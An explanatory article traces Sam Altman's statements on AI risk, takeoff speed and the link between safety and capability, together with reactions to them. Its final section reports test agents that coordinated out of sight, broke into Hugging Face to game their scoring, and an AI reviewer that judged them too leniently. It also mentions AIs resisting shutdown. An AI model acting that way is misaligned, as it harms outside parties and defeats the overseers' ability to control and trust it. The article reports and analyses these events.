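OpenAI qualified this part of the answer in its February 2023 post, making points Altman had left out on stage. The company wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress could cause major changes "surprisingly quickly". It expected the final stages of the transition to go "pretty quickly" even if the transition started slowly.

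The argument for a fast takeoff is that once AI can do AI research, each generation of models helps to build the next one sooner, a process called recursive self-improvement. One commenter on the LessWrong transcript thought that the idea of a gradual takeoff had become popular mainly because it sounded more sophisticated, and that nothing about how deep learning works ruled out a sudden jump. In 2023 the argument for a fast takeoff was almost entirely theoretical, but there is now some data.

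In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models, and people supervised the work, so 26 per cent is not the share that would continue without them. The measure is rough, but such a large rise in six months is hard to dismiss.

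OpenAI published its own figures that month, which showed that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August. Several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, now handled much of that work. But according to Fortune (2026), a person still had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and researchers rarely gave agents high-level planning.

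If AI were already greatly speeding up its own development, new models should be improving faster than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, gives some idea of whether they are. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, five points above the previous record. That gain equals about four months of progress at the old rate, and Epoch AI (November 2026) found in *The Epoch Brief* that the score was above the earlier trend. A week later it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

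Two good models in one month don't establish an acceleration, although an acceleration would have to start with something like this. For now, the share of research that AI leads is rising much faster than the quality of new models. One explanation is that experiments need computing power however quickly an agent can design them, and another is that people still decide which ones matter. Sanders notes that many researchers doubt a fast takeoff is close, citing limits on computing power and energy, and the complexity of the real world.

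Whether the takeoff has been slow so far depends on when it began. If it began in June 2025, as Altman wrote, it has lasted eighteen months without producing systems far beyond people in every field, which rules out a takeoff of days or a few months. If there is no AGI yet, the takeoff in the usual sense hasn't started, and the evidence covers only the period before it. A year's worth of progress on the Epoch index in a month or two would count against Altman, especially if labs also reported that their agents no longer needed people to step in.

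In 2023 Altman told Loizos that the world was heading for a slow takeoff. He now seems less sure that it will stay slow without help, and he wants governments to help make sure that it does. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 he and Greg Brockman called for AI labs to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. A week later, on the a16z podcast, he said his confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people was "not super-high", and that there would have to be limits on "how fast and how far" it could go. He admitted that this was a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist" to accept.

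## The best case and "lights out for all of us"

An audience member asked Altman for his best and worst cases for AI and, "more pointedly", what he would and wouldn't like to see come of it. His answer ran to several hundred words, and the phrase "lights out for all of us" became famous.

Altman first described the best case as "so unbelievably good" that he could only partly imagine it. With AI's help, people might discover more in one year than humanity had in the previous 70,000. They might send probes "out to the whole universe" and find out what was going on there. He also expected abundance, and systems that would help people resolve deadlocks. He said anyone who started talking about all this would sound like "a really crazy person".

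Altman said the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and he thought it was important to say so. He didn't explain how it would happen or how likely it was. In the short term he was more worried about "an accidental misuse case" where "someone gets a super powerful", a phrase he left unfinished. He added that it wasn't as if the AI "wakes up and decides to be evil". He said "traditional AI safety thinkers" reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe AGI. Still, he wanted to see "much much more" safety and alignment work, which he thought was almost the same as making AI more capable.

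According to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, Altman returned to the theme of "lights out" when someone later asked him about safety in other fields, such as driverless cars. He said engineers had decades of practice at making ordinary technology safe, but that AGI needed its own category because the stakes were so high and "the irreversible situations are so easy to imagine".

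### How the press changed it

Jimenez's PC Gamer article, *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'*, correctly quotes Altman's remarks about the bad case and about misuse, one after the other. Its headline combines them, making misuse the cause of the catastrophe, a link Altman never made. He said he was *more* worried about misuse in the short term, which makes it a separate and nearer danger.

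Fortune changed "bad" to "worst" and also moved "I think". Bove quotes Altman as saying "I think the worst case is lights-out for all of us", but in the transcript "I think" belongs to a separate clause about this being important to say. Fortune's version drops that clause and makes Altman sound less sure of the catastrophe itself. Bove also wrote that Altman considered AI's future a toss-up, but Altman gave no odds that evening.

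### The best case so far

In October 2025 Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-5 was the first model to show "a glimmer of AI doing new science". He said these were very small things, but that GPT-6 might really be able to do new science (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). By September 2026 he expected OpenAI's next model, Astra, to be the first to invent new things "in a way that matters", and he warned that coming models would be "sobering for everybody" (Axios, 2026).

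The best evidence for Altman's best case comes from mathematics. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning…* (The Decoder, May 2026). On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem, a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

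These are real discoveries, and few people in 2023 would have expected them so soon, but they are still far from what Altman described. About a hundred 88-hour runs fit in a year. A hundred results like the Navier–Stokes proof would be an astonishing year for mathematics, but over the last 70,000 years people also developed farming, writing, medicine and physics. Mathematics is also an unusually quick subject for an AI to work in because a computer can check a proof, whereas researchers testing a new drug still have to give it to patients and wait for the results.

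Altman was still talking about the probes in October 2025, when he described to Cowen the moment when a superintelligence has been tested and is about to launch them. He wanted to know what the person at the keyboard should type. He had no answer himself, and when an acquaintance who was going to see the Dalai Lama offered to pass on a question about AI, he chose that one.

### An AI that "decides to be evil"

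Several readers on LessWrong objected to the remark about safety thinkers. One said Altman was "inventing a guy to be mad at" and asked who actually thinks of AI models as people. Another agreed that people on the forum said some silly things, partly because they compared AI with humans too readily, but thought Altman had misdescribed the worry. This commenter also disliked the hint that anyone who expects an AI to behave badly must be inclined to behave badly themselves.

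In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman explained why the worry doesn't require an evil AI. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought the evil machine of science fiction was less likely than one that didn't care about people either way and wiped them out while pursuing some other goal. He compared this to people washing their hands without wishing the bacteria any harm. He had also learned as a student in Stanford's AI lab that programs often reach their targets in ways nobody predicted.

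His second post that year, reproduced in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*, also makes "accidental misuse" look like a muddled phrase. In it he separated two dangers: malevolent people using machine intelligence to attack, say, financial markets or air traffic control, and the "accident" case, in which developers build a system that then acts unpredictably. In 2023 he combined "accidental" and "misuse" and stopped before explaining what he meant.

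The commenter who found Altman dismissive agreed that misuse does more of the harm in the short term. But the commenter argued that the short term might be quite short, and that most people would care more about, for example, a 3 per cent chance of dying within ten years. The commenter put the chance that fears about alignment were totally overblown at around 50 per cent, yet still found Altman's side of the argument more worrying, because if he was wrong, humanity could permanently lose control.

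The same commenter pointed out that misuse and misalignment can be hard to tell apart. Suppose someone steals a model from OpenAI and runs it recklessly, and the model escapes control and causes a disaster. OpenAI could fairly call this misuse, since the thief wasn't authorized to run the model. But a properly aligned model wouldn't have escaped, so misalignment was also a cause of the disaster.

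People have made versions of this complaint to Altman since OpenAI began. Future of Life Institute's *Should AI be open*, an essay first published in December 2015, quotes his hope that many AIs together would stop the occasional "Dr. Evil". It objects that everyone kept discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence, "as if it were a microwave or something".

### "Almost the same thing"

Altman complained that people see researchers who make AI more capable as bad and those who make it safe as good. He thought progress in capability and progress in safety had helped each other, and that deep learning, the method behind all these models, would "solve all of these problems".

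He had given some of his reasons earlier in the evening. Before language models, he said, the field had been heading towards agents that played games against each other, learning to deceive and kill. People can tell a language model in plain words what they want it to do and which values to follow. He said this didn't work perfectly yet, but worked a little and would get better. If so, a model that understands language better should also follow its instructions better.

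In the most careful reply on LessWrong, a commenter argued that this compares the wrong things. A more capable system may well have a better idea of what people want, but a weak system was never going to kill anyone, so making it more capable can't reduce that danger. A system needs to be safe when it first becomes able to do great harm, and reaching that point sooner doesn't help. The commenter could imagine a later stage at which dangerous systems became safer as they got smarter, for example because they could defend people against other AIs, but said that was "obviously not where we are at now".

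The commenter granted Altman two points. The first is that a smarter AI is less likely to crash a car, or to start a war by misreading a military crisis. The second is that much safety work also makes models more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Avoiding all such work to slow AI down would mean giving up realistic ways of making it safe in return for a small delay.

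Another commenter disagreed about the delay, arguing that OpenAI's alignment team had used that kind of training to make its models follow instructions, which helped ChatGPT arrive much earlier. ChatGPT then brought Google and billions of dollars into the race. This commenter thought safety researchers should pick work that does little for general ability, such as looking for hidden faults in a model. The first commenter replied with some figures, which they said were guesses. If a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and never worried about speeding things up, they would probably add less than 1 per cent to the overall pace. Even another tenth working purely on capability might add only 3 per cent. The first commenter therefore preferred ten units of safety that came with one unit of capability to one unit of safety that came with none.

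Altman was therefore partly right about everyday faults, but he gave no good reason to think the same holds for catastrophic ones. He also hasn't consistently held that progress on safety and progress on capabilities are almost the same thing. In 2015 he wrote that the necessary safety research was "almost entirely separate" from the work of getting AI to function. AI was very different then, so he may have had good reasons for changing his mind. But in September 2026 he told Axios that "from here on" OpenAI would probably be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". If the two were almost the same, one could hardly fall so far behind that the other had to wait for it.

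### Whether he meant it

A company's warning that its product could end the world may be a kind of advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* makes a subtler argument about Altman's 2026 remarks. Four days after the "sobering" interview, he told the same reporter that this was the best time in the world to start a company. The article argues that OpenAI needs people to believe both messages, because optimism helps with a public that has turned against AI, while a company that warns about its own products looks responsible and is "harder to legislate against".

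*What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the company's promises conflicting and its approach a political strategy. Its writer wanted journalists to press Altman for specific answers, for instance by asking what percentage of OpenAI's staff worked only on long-term safety.

The best reply is that Altman was saying this before he had anything to sell. Both of his 2015 posts predate OpenAI, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy noted that he then had no money or reputation at stake in AGI. He was also gloomier than he would be on stage in 2023, writing that machine intelligence could solve many of humanity's serious problems, but that in his opinion this was "not the default case". And he asked for regulation that would have inconvenienced any AI company. Governments would inspect companies' progress, and might require them to do the riskiest work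 on computers cut off from all networks and to have a person approve each step when software was improving itself.

This is good evidence that he believed it in 2015, but weaker evidence about his motives now, since people can believe something and also find it useful to say. He was also not a complete outsider when he wrote the posts, because he helped found OpenAI later that year.

### What he has warned about since

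Altman soon sounded more like the safety thinkers he had teased. About six weeks after the interview, he wrote in a blog post that "a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world", and that an autocratic regime with a big enough lead could do so too. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed* (Shin, 2023) took this to mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear war, which is more than the signatories had said. That June, Altman said he lost the most sleep over the hypothetical idea that OpenAI had already done "something really bad" by launching ChatGPT.

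His fullest account came at a banking conference in July 2025, when someone asked what kept him up at night. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records three "scary categories". In the first, a "bad guy" gets superintelligence first and uses it to make a bioweapon or attack the power grid or the banks, and nobody else has a system strong enough to defend against it. In the second, people lose control of an AI that doesn't want them to turn it off. Altman was less concerned about this than about the bad guy, but called it "a very grave concern" if it happened.

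In the third category, models "kind of accidentally take over the world" without anyone meaning harm. People come to rely on systems that are smarter than they are and can't really be understood. Altman said it was already common for young people to feel unable to make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything. Later, a president might be unable to do better than follow ChatGPT's advice, or Altman might hand OpenAI over to it. Society could give away much of its power to decide even if each decision was right at the time.

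By October he was telling Cowen that this kind of takeover was "much scarier and more interesting" than a bad guy or an AI that takes over on purpose. He now stressed persuasion, saying that if the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, it might gradually convince everyone of something without anybody intending it. Cowen, a professor, said he found people pretty hard to persuade, and Altman hoped Cowen was right. Earlier in the same conversation, though, Altman had said "shame on me" if OpenAI wasn't the first big company run by an AI chief executive. Three months before, he had used handing the company over to an AI as an example of how things could go wrong.

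### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested Altman's distinction between misuse and an evil AI. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation group METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were messaging one another. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

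The test's designers had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and those agents started looking for other ways to get a passing score. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows that they went ahead even though they recognised the attack was outside their task.

The agents were only trying to get a pass mark, and no human attacker was using them. That makes the incident much closer to the scenario in Altman's 2015 post than to ordinary misuse or a malicious AI. In the post, a program pursuing some other goal does harm in a way its makers hadn't predicted.

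The incident could perhaps count as "accidental misuse". Wijk and colleagues noted that OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test. OpenAI had also trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain why they took requests from one another. But if the phrase includes developers losing control of their own system during a test, it includes most of what safety researchers mean by misalignment. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, and that the behaviour behind it had emerged more than two months earlier.

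The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to go through about 1,300 transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and judging the attacking agents too kindly, though they didn't catch it lying. This casts more doubt on the details of the attacking agents' reasoning than on the finding that they worked together and broke into another company's systems.

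Analysts told Semafor that the agents' coordination significantly raised the risk of AI escaping human control (*OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks*, 2026). Altman was more guarded, telling Axios that he based his case for caution on how fast models were improving and on their becoming "superhuman in many of their capabilities", rather than on one incident "that people can project all sorts of things onto". He said he didn't want to sound "too doomer" because so far it had all gone better than people expected.
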